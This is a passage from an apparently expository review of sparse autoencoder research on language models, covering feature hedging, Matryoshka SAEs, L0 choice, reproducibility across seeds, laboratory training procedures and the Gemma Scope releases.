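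Any correlation between features can cause hedging, even without a hierarchy. If a feature without its own latent is negatively correlated with one that has a latent, that latent takes on a negative component of the missing feature. Hedging comes from having too few latents, so it gets worse as SAEs get narrower, whereas absorption gets worse as they get wider.

The team measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and still present at 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent whose decoder direction lost the largest component along the new one responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

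### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss so that general latents have to work without help from specific ones. They put the latents in a fixed order and define nested prefixes of the dictionary, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the prefixes contained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and finally all 65,536. Each training step works as follows:

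1. The encoder computes the strengths of all latents once, and BatchTopK selects the active ones.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone, which gives a first squared error.
3. The decoder adds the contributions of the next 4,096 latents, which gives a second error, and continues in this way through the remaining groups.
4. Training minimizes the sum of the five errors, plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.

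If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where m runs over the five prefix sizes.

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first prefix and the latent for "short" is added in the second. If "short" absorbs the letter, the first prefix reconstructs none of p + c, and its squared error is 2. If the parent latent fires, only c is missing, and the error is 1. The other four prefixes can reconstruct p + c exactly in both cases. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every such token, which can outweigh the benefit of freeing a slot. This protection works only between groups, because two latents in the same group are always included or left out together, so one can still absorb the other without increasing the loss.

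On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also scored well on most other benchmark tasks, but it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. Google DeepMind later used the Matryoshka method for Gemma Scope 2.

Matryoshka SAEs also hedge more, because the smallest prefix is in effect a narrow SAE. As a partial remedy, *Feature Hedging* proposes giving less weight to the errors of the smaller prefixes. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so with suitable weights the two can cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner error gave a nearly perfect SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 for each successively smaller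 prefix improved several benchmark scores. But a single weight per prefix can't always balance hedging and absorption for every feature, because features differ in how strongly they correlate.

### Choosing the wrong L0

The wrong number of active latents can cause similar mixing even in a dictionary with room for every feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from five features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature tended to appear with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE started at the correct solution but had its L0 set to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the feature that tended to appear with them.

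A larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, compared two SAEs restricted to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features. Selecting by reconstruction error at equal L0 would therefore have favored the trained SAE over the one with the correct dictionary.

An L0 that was too high also mixed features, but it left many latents correct, while one that was too low affected all of them. When training began with too many active latents and the number was reduced to 11, the SAE learned the right features. It never fully recovered when training began with too few.

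Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing L0 from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents become more alike when they mix features, and in the toy models this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way coincided with the best results at detecting labeled concepts from a few latents. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0, which is plausible but hard to confirm because nobody knows the true L0 of a language model or whether it has one.

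### Agreement between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations might still differ because they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed.

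Latents have no natural order, so the study matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. It did this separately for the encoder directions and the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the share was 30%.

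Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were interpretable, so a single run evidently misses some concepts that another run finds. On average, though, they scored lower than shared ones. One unmatched latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in other languages.

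The encoder's activation function affected how many latents two runs shared. Earlier work had found over 90% of latents shared between runs on GPT-2, but it used smaller SAEs with a ReLU. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agree more between runs than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) shows the same pattern on GPT-2 small. At an L0 of about 32, its score for consistency between seeds was 0.91 for ReLU, 0.83 for both TopK and BatchTopK, which reduce shrinkage, and 0.71 for Matryoshka, which reduces absorption.

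How much this matters depends on what the unstable latents do. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated for each latent the chance that a similar one would appear in another run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they spanned similar low-dimensional subspaces in every run. For example, two runs may produce the same plane but represent it with different pairs of directions, in which case only the plane is a reproducible finding about the model.

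### More data and longer training

Some of the disagreement between runs comes from stopping training too early. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu tracked TopK SAEs on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while the similarity between runs kept rising for over 1,000 epochs. It leveled off at an average cosine similarity of 0.73, well short of 1.

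In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured what an SAE can do separately from which latents it contains. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, the loss recovered with 25 million activations was close to the reference SAE's, and the ability to detect a concept from a single latent hardly depended on the amount of data. Several other scores rose and fell with no clear trend.

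The latents themselves were far from stable. The table shows results under Paulo and Belrose's criterion and under a weaker one, which requires the encoder and decoder pairings to give a latent the same partner but sets no minimum similarity.

| SAE | Activations | Same partner | Same partner and similarity above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
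| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

A common partner alone is weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature. For example, one weakly matched pair consisted of a latent for the word "average" in statistical text and a latent for LaTeX code and other mathematical formatting.

Even the stricter figures may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights, and runs with different seeds would probably agree less. The study's main comparison also lacks an estimate of the maximum overlap to expect. If two SAEs trained on 500 million activations with different seeds shared only 40% of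 their latents, 29% would be fairly close to that maximum.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend small training sets when the work needs only good functional scores, and explicit reproducibility checks when it treats individual latents as findings. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* and argue that the whole field should prioritize consistency between runs.

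### Whether any width gives canonical units

Some researchers hoped that a wide enough SAE would find the model's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls such features canonical units and defines them as unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided further).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether smaller SAEs were complete by adding latents from larger ones, mainly using SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents trained on GPT-2 small. If a latent had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE, adding it usually improved reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For instance, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the SAE with 768. Latents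 above 0.7 mostly repeated information the smaller SAE already had, and adding them made reconstruction worse unless they replaced their counterparts.

Larger SAEs are more complete, but their latents may be less atomic. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each color and shape, and two of them fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one fires. Training for sparsity encourages this, as it encourages absorption, but here neither feature (blue or square) implies the other.

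Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including ones for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

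This is good evidence that latents share meaningful components, but weaker evidence that they are not atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A model could also have a genuine Einstein feature whose direction happens to overlap with those for science and Germany. Leask and colleagues' advice to try several widths and choose one that suits the task holds whether or not latents are atomic.

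### The case that larger dictionaries keep what smaller ones find

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea of true features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, and that these directions overlap little enough for the features to be recoverable. They prove that if all combinations of K features occur, any shorter list that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least 2K directions at once.

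A real SAE has fewer latents than there are features and reconstructs its input only approximately. Even then, they prove that an SAE with m latents, the correct sparsity and a nearly optimal loss finds the most common features. The guarantee covers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. It is weak because, if a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features it covers grows only with √m, so 32 times as many latents cover about 5.7 times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of features than the guarantee covers.

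The theory predicts that common latents remain as the dictionary grows. Peng's team tested this with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs. SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for PCA.

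The team also predicted that general latents lost through splitting would return in larger dictionaries. For words starting with "a", the smallest SAE had a latent that activated on at least 88% of the words with each of four two-letter beginnings. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" activated on only 24% of the words in "ab-", 34% in "ap-" and 39% in "as-", because more specific latents activated instead. In the SAE with 131,072 latents, a latent for "a" activated on at least 93% of each group, and the specific latents existed alongside it.

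This recovery came from more active latents as well as greater width. The team allowed 32 active latents in the smaller SAEs and up to 128 in the largest. When they gave the smaller SAEs as many as the largest, the dip disappeared. This supports the argument in *Sparse but Wrong* that too low an L0 causes much of the trouble. It also fits the example of p and c, because merging the two saves an active latent, which doesn't help a TopK SAE that already has enough.

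### How far the findings conflict

The headline figures are compatible. The 70% that Peng and colleagues report is about 2,900 latents in a small dictionary, which would be 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B is about 39,000 latents in a large dictionary. A stable core of common features and an unstable remainder would produce both results. Peng and colleagues found that common latents were more likely to persist, and in the seed experiments the latents that fired most often tended to appear in every run. The criteria also differ, because Peng's main test compares only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to match.

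The two teams do disagree about the effect of scale. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow, while Peng's team expects larger SAEs to recover a growing number of stable features if L0 is set correctly. The share of latents that are shared can fall while their number rises, so part of this disagreement is about which of the two to measure. The effect of L0 is harder to reconcile, because increasing k on Pythia-160M reduced the overlap between seeds, although Peng's theory implies that too small a k is a source of instability.

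The canonical-units dispute also depends on L0. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues used, L0 stayed between 42 and 44 as width grew from 3,072 to 98,304. Peng's team would expect latents to combine features at such a low L0. They found that latents for different two-letter beginnings had a median cosine similarity of 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in an SAE with 131,072 latents and a higher k. Nobody has repeated the meta-SAE experiment on GPT-2 with L0 raised along with width.

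Peng's results also come from an embedding model, which condenses a text into one vector that represents its overall meaning. A language model's residual stream has a vector for every token, which also carries spelling, position and whatever later layers need to predict the next word. The team calls residual streams a natural next test. Until someone runs that test, their evidence for stable features does not directly cover the activations most SAEs are trained on.

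## Training procedures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The latents an SAE learns depend on its width, L0 and random seed, and also on which activations researchers collect, how they scale them, how they start and pace the training, and what they do about latents that never fire. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published detailed procedures, and they have tested and borrowed from one another's.

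### Collecting and scaling activations

Anthropic trained its 2023 SAEs on the neuron activations of an MLP layer. In 2024, all three laboratories trained on the residual stream, though at different depths. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The residual stream also has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so training on it takes less compute. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, hoping it would have many features but not yet be specialized in predicting the next token.

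At Google DeepMind, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained the SAEs in *Gemma Scope* at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, on the attention heads' outputs, the MLP output and the residual stream. They saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk and used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the model to regenerate them.

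Lieberum's team at Google DeepMind discarded activations from padding, start and end tokens, then shuffled the rest in buckets of about a million. They multiplied all activations at a site by one constant so that the average squared length was 1. Anthropic also used a single constant but aimed for a typical length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions. OpenAI normalized each token's activation vector separately, subtracting the mean of its entries and then scaling it to length 1.

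Penalty coefficients therefore don't carry over between laboratories. Multiplying all activations by s multiplies the squared error by s² and the L1 term by s, so λ must also be multiplied by s to give the same SAE. For n = 4,096, Anthropic's and DeepMind's scales differ by a factor of 64. Scaling by a single constant also preserves the relative lengths of different tokens' activations. An activation 100 times as long as the others can contribute 10,000 times as much squared error, whereas OpenAI's scaling gives every token the same weight.

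### Starting weights

All three laboratories now initialize the encoder as the decoder's transpose, up to scaling, and then train the two as separate matrices. This is a compromise between the tied and separate encoders of 2023. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, described the method in April, and Gao's team arrived at it around the same time. Lieberum's team adopted it from both.

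The best evidence for matched initialization comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared SAEs on GPT-2 small with and without it. It substantially reduced reconstruction error and helped prevent dead latents. A likely reason is that each latent starts out firing on inputs that its own decoder direction helps reconstruct.

OpenAI and DeepMind subtract the decoder's offset b from the input before encoding, while Anthropic stopped doing so in 2024. Both versions can represent the same functions, because the encoder's offset a can absorb the difference: E(x − b) + a = Ex + (a − Eb). The choice therefore affects only the course of training. By January 2025, Anthropic initialized the encoder's offsets so that about 10,000 latents fired on each input, and training then made the SAE sparser (*Circuits Updates*, 2025). This fits the toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong*, where starting with too many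 active latents also worked better.

### How the losses diverged

Anthropic kept the L1 penalty through the spring of 2024 but changed how it treats the decoder. If dᵢ is column i of D, the revised loss in Anthropic's April notes is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

Halving a feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction leaves this penalty unchanged, so the directions no longer need a fixed length of 1. The team considered this its most important change since 2023. Templeton's team used the same loss, with λ = 5, for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs.

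OpenAI dropped the penalty and added a term for dead latents to the squared error:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖².

Here e = x − x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction error, and ê is a reconstruction of e that uses only dead latents. The coefficient α is typically 1/32.

In June 2024, before changing its own design, Anthropic tested two of its rivals' designs, TopK and Gated SAEs, and confirmed that both reconstructed activations better than its L1 SAEs at the same L0. Blinded ratings of 100 latents showed no discernible difference in quality. Depending on the cutoff and L0, both designs also produced more latents that fired on over 1% or 0.1% of tokens. Anthropic had seen this side effect in February, when it tried a penalty based on the tanh function. That penalty improved reconstruction, but many latents fired very often and were hard to interpret, so the team shelved it. After the June comparison,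 the team suspected that frequently firing latents accompany any method that reduces shrinkage, and that they may be harmless if L0 is low.

The tanh penalty returned in January 2025, combined with DeepMind's JumpReLU. Anthropic's loss became

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ_S Σᵢ tanh(c fᵢ‖dᵢ‖) + λ_P Σᵢ ReLU(θᵢ − zᵢ)‖dᵢ‖,

where zᵢ is a latent's pre-activation and θᵢ its threshold. (The published formula has fᵢ in the last term, but the term's name, "pre-act loss", indicates that zᵢ is meant.) The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With c = 4 and a direction of length 1, a strength of 0.1 costs 0.38λ_S, while strengths of 1 and 2 both cost almost exactly λ_S. The penalty thus acts like L1 on weak activations and like L0 on strong ones. The last term pulls inactive latents towards their thresholds.

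### DeepMind's additions for Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind went from Gated SAEs to JumpReLU within a few months, and the first Gemma Scope used the JumpReLU loss unchanged. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, replaced its penalty, λ‖f‖₀, for their SAEs on the Gemma 3 models. If L* is the desired number of active latents, the new penalty is

λ (2/L*)(‖f‖₀ − L*)².

The new penalty's slope with respect to the number of active latents is 4λ(‖f‖₀/L* − 1). For a given λ, this depends only on the ratio of the actual number to the target, so the same λ can exert similar pressure at targets of 10 and 100. McDougall's team intended the slope to match the old penalty's slope of λ when the number of active latents is twice the target. The printed formula gives 4λ at that point and λ at 1.25 times the target, so anyone who reuses an old λ will get a stronger push than the team intended.

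A second penalty discourages latents from firing too often. A latent's frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch, so the artificial gradients that train JumpReLU thresholds can also reduce this frequency. An aggressive version of this penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The SAEs also used Matryoshka training.

McDougall's team then fine-tuned a few SAEs on their effect on the language model. They measured the change in its next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the reconstruction changes nothing. With MSE for the mean squared error, the loss is

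L = (MSE + αβ KL)/(1 + β), with α = MSE/KL.

Training treats α as a constant, so the gradient is proportional to

∇MSE/MSE + β ∇KL/KL.

A 1% reduction in KL therefore counts β times as much as a 1% reduction in squared error, whatever the size of either, so researchers don't need to rebalance the two terms for every layer and width.

For the chat versions of Gemma 3, Google DeepMind took SAEs trained on the base models and fine-tuned them on conversations. The prompts came from two public datasets, and the Gemma models generated the replies. This let the SAEs adapt to the text that a chat model produces without learning a new dictionary from scratch.

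### Pacing the training

All three laboratories use Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. Most other settings differ.

| Setting | Anthropic, April 2024 | Anthropic, January 2025 | OpenAI, 2024 | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations per batch | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 | 131,072 for most runs | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | Set by trial runs | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
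| Change in learning rate | Falls to 0 over last 20% | Falls to 0 over last 20% | None | Rises over first 1,000 steps | Rises over first 1,000 steps |
| Adam's β₁ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty reaches full strength | After 5% of training | At the end | No penalty | After 10,000 steps | After 50,000 steps |
| Length of decoder columns | Free | Free | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Adam setting β₁ controls how much earlier gradients affect each update, and Google DeepMind kept a value for it that Anthropic tried and then dropped. Early in 2024, Anthropic listed β₁ = 0 as an improvement. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* by Google DeepMind (2024) reports that the change sometimes helped and never hurt, so the team adopted it. By March, after other changes and bug fixes at Anthropic, several earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference. Anthropic went back to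 0.9, while DeepMind was still using 0 in Gemma Scope 2.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both raise the sparsity penalty gradually, because a strong penalty at the start can switch latents off before their directions become useful. Anthropic's early schedule raised it over 5% of training, which is 10,000 steps at the default length of 200,000, the same number as in Gemma Scope. But most Gemma Scope SAEs trained for about 2 million steps, so the increase took up only 0.5% of their training. Both laboratories later raised the penalty over a longer period.

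### Reviving dead latents

A latent that never fires gets no gradient from a ReLU, so it can't recover by itself. "Towards Monosemanticity" (Bricken et al., 2023) periodically resampled dead latents, giving them new weights aimed at inputs the SAE reconstructed badly. Resampling became less effective in larger SAEs, and in January 2024 Anthropic reported that more than half the latents in very large SAEs could still be dead.

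The same notes proposed an extra loss called ghost grads:

1. The SAE reconstructs the activation as usual, which leaves an error e.
2. A second pass uses only the dead latents, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU so that every one of them gets a gradient.
3. The procedure scales their combined output to half the length of e and measures how badly it matches e.
4. It rescales this mismatch to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the total.

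Google DeepMind found that ghost grads did worse than resampling. Because step 4 fixes the size of the added loss, a lone dead latent gets a far larger gradient than each latent would if thousands were dead. Multiplying the added loss by the share of latents that are dead made ghost grads about as good as resampling but not clearly better, so DeepMind kept resampling as its default at the time.

This correction may also explain why Anthropic's loss got worse when it fixed a bug that had marked all latents as dead at the start of training. DeepMind found that treating all latents as dead helped when it used the original ghost grads, but not after its correction. The bug had probably helped by spreading the ghost grads over more latents.

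By April, Anthropic had dropped both methods because fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training. Templeton and colleagues found a higher share in the three SAEs they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, where they counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest SAE had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about 4.3 times as many live ones.

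OpenAI's auxiliary loss is a simpler relative of ghost grads. It takes the 512 latents with the highest pre-activations among those that have not fired for about 10 million tokens, and trains them to reconstruct the error e. This adds about 10% to the compute. In Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 used the auxiliary loss and the matched starting weights, and only 7% of its latents were dead. That left about 15 million live latents, compared with 12 million in Anthropic's SAE, which was twice as wide. The language models differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the tests on GPT-2 small also support the conclusion that these methods keep more latents alive.

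Anthropic later introduced its own remedies, the pre-activation term and the encoder offsets described above. The Gemma Scope papers describe no separate remedy, and JumpReLU SAEs had shown few dead latents in earlier tests. The laboratories have largely solved the problem of dead latents in different ways, but nobody has compared their current remedies on the same activations.

### When to stop

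For a given language model, the compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller SAEs to find the best way to divide compute between the two. The lowest loss they could reach fell approximately as a power law in compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to choose the number of training steps for their SAE with 34 million latents, which had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance.

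Gao and colleagues fitted a similar law but argued that minimizing loss for a given amount of compute is a questionable goal. A wider dictionary reduces error more easily because it has more ways to represent each activation, but researchers train SAEs to get good latents. They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped falling. This required a number of tokens that grew as about n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is now the number of latents. Doubling the number of latents takes about 1.5 times as many tokens.

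For SAEs on GPT-4 trained to this point, they fitted the error as a function of n and k, the number of active latents:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

Each doubling of the dictionary size n cuts the first term by about 11% at k = 32 and about 14% at k = 128. The second term doesn't depend on n and is 0.20 at k = 32, so the fit implies that even an unlimited number of latents would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained. Unlimited width is far outside the tested range, and the law must fail at some width, since an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly.

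OpenAI's largest SAE trained on 40 billion tokens but did not reach convergence, the point where error stops falling, because that would have taken too much compute. DeepMind trained Gemma Scope's SAEs on fixed budgets of 4 billion tokens for those with about 16,000 latents, 16 billion for those with about a million, and 8 billion for the rest. The widest SAEs have 64 times as many latents as the narrowest but trained on four times as many tokens. OpenAI found that the tokens needed for convergence grow roughly as the number of latents to the power of 0.6, which would call for about 12 times as many. If this also holds for Gemma 2, DeepMind's widest SAEs are further from convergence than its narrow ones, which could make their latents less reproducible.

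### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) later tested all this preprocessing. Many language models produce extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. Attention heads attend to these tokens by default when no others are relevant. The values are so large that most of the variance in a middle layer can lie along one direction, the first principal component. This direction accounted for at least 93% of the variance in seven of the ten models the study examined.

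This inflates explained variance, because an SAE can score well by reconstructing that one direction. If w is the direction's share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

(unexplained share of the remaining variance)/(unexplained share of all variance) ≈ 1/(1 − w).

When a single dominant direction holds 97% of the variance, as in GPT-2, the usual explained-variance score understates the error in the remaining variance by a factor of about 33. On Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of all variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

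The direction also causes the latents that seem most important to be the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with different random seeds and ranked latents by how much worse the model's predictions became without them. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

To see why, suppose the dominant direction in a two-dimensional space is (1, 0). One latent with that direction can reconstruct (12, 0) with a strength of 12. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reconstruct it with strengths of 10 each, because their vertical parts cancel. If TopK has a free slot, both solutions give the same reconstruction error, so each run can settle on different latents. Removing one of the pair leaves a vertical error of 8, which makes that latent look important. An L1 penalty is lower for the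 single latent, because its strength is 12 and the pair's total is 20.

Experiments support this account. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of recurring top-50 latents from 6% to 95%, while changing L0 and the error outside the dominant direction by less than 1% each. For ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the share was 95% to 100% in all eight models tested. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU did much worse where one direction dominated. Moving away from L1 fixed shrinkage but also removed a pressure that made these latents consistent.

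Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred across seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the direction fell in every model tested, by 0.8% to 33.9%. Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44% to 68% of latents recurred, so most of the disagreement between seeds has other causes. Automated interpretability scores for the top latents improved in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B.

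How much this affects published SAEs depends on preprocessing. OpenAI's per-token scaling largely prevents the inflated score. For its GPT-2 SAEs, the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction was 1.03 times the overall unexplained share on scaled activations, compared with 10.9 times on the original activations. Discarding the first token, as DeepMind does, reduces the direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The study's own SAEs kept such tokens and scaled all tokens by a single factor, so its most dramatic figures describe a setup with less filtering than DeepMind's.

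DeepMind's procedure gave different results on different models. The median ratio was at most 1.05 for the first Gemma Scope and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, although McDougall's team had largely kept the earlier training method. The study didn't isolate the cause, but Gemma 3 may have larger outliers outside the tokens that DeepMind discards. Preprocessing that works for one model family therefore needs rechecking on the next.

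## Large open releases and the defaults they spread

Most researchers who use SAEs don't choose the preprocessing or the loss, because they download SAEs that someone else has trained. Training a single SAE is manageable, but training a full set takes far more compute. Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,072 latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so training on 8 billion tokens took about a day. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with three sites each, so training SAEs at five levels of sparsity per site would take 630 runs, or about 21 months on the same eight chips. The activations from a single site also take up about 100 tebibytes of disk space.

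Outsiders could do little with the largest SAEs from Anthropic and OpenAI, because the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are not public.

### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on July 31, and the paper followed in August. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents. Most of these SAEs cover three sites in every layer at two widths, which gives 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 42 × 3 × 2 = 252 for Gemma 2 9B. Counting the different levels of sparsity, the team published over 2,000 SAEs. The attention SAEs for the 2B model alone, in the *gemma-scope-2b-pt-att* repository, take up 175 gigabytes.

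Outside this core, coverage was uneven. (Papers usually give widths in multiples of 1,024, so 16K means 16,384 latents.)

- Gemma 2 2B has 16K and 64K SAEs at every layer, and Gemma 2 9B has 16K and 128K.
- The 27B model has 128K SAEs at three layers.
- The chat version of the 9B model has 16K and 128K SAEs at three layers.
- A complete series of widths from 16K to 512K exists at only one layer per model, layer 12 of the 2B and layer 20 of the 9B.

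The chat model got so few SAEs of its own that it mattered whether SAEs trained on the base model would work on it. Lieberum and colleagues tested this on replies generated by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base-model SAEs harmed its predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model did. They explained less of the variance in its activations, perhaps because they missed chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. The comparison also favored the base-model SAEs, because the chat SAEs had been trained on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting rather than on conversations.

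The suite is weaker on languages other than English. Of the types of text the team tested, its SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual dataset, probably because their training text was mostly English.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on December 19, 2025. It covers Gemma 3 at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer, with 16K or 256K latents and a target L0 of 10 or 100. For four layers per model, the release offers more settings, including residual-stream SAEs with 1M latents. For one combination of width and L0 at these layers, it also includes SAEs trained from several random seeds, so users can check whether a latent reappears in another training run.

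Every layer also has transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of rebuilding their own input. Some are skip-transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output:

ŷ = Df + b + Wx.

The matrix W handles the part of the layer's computation that is linear, leaving the latents to represent the rest.

Two other designs span several layers. A crosscoder is an SAE trained jointly on activations from multiple layers, here the four layers with extra settings. Each latent reads from one of these layers and writes to that layer and the later ones. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does the same for MLP computations across the whole model. Its decoder has to cover every pairing of a layer with itself or a later layer, so its parameters grow roughly with the square of the number of layers. A 26-layer model has 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 such pairs. McDougall's team trained CLTs only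 for the two smallest models.

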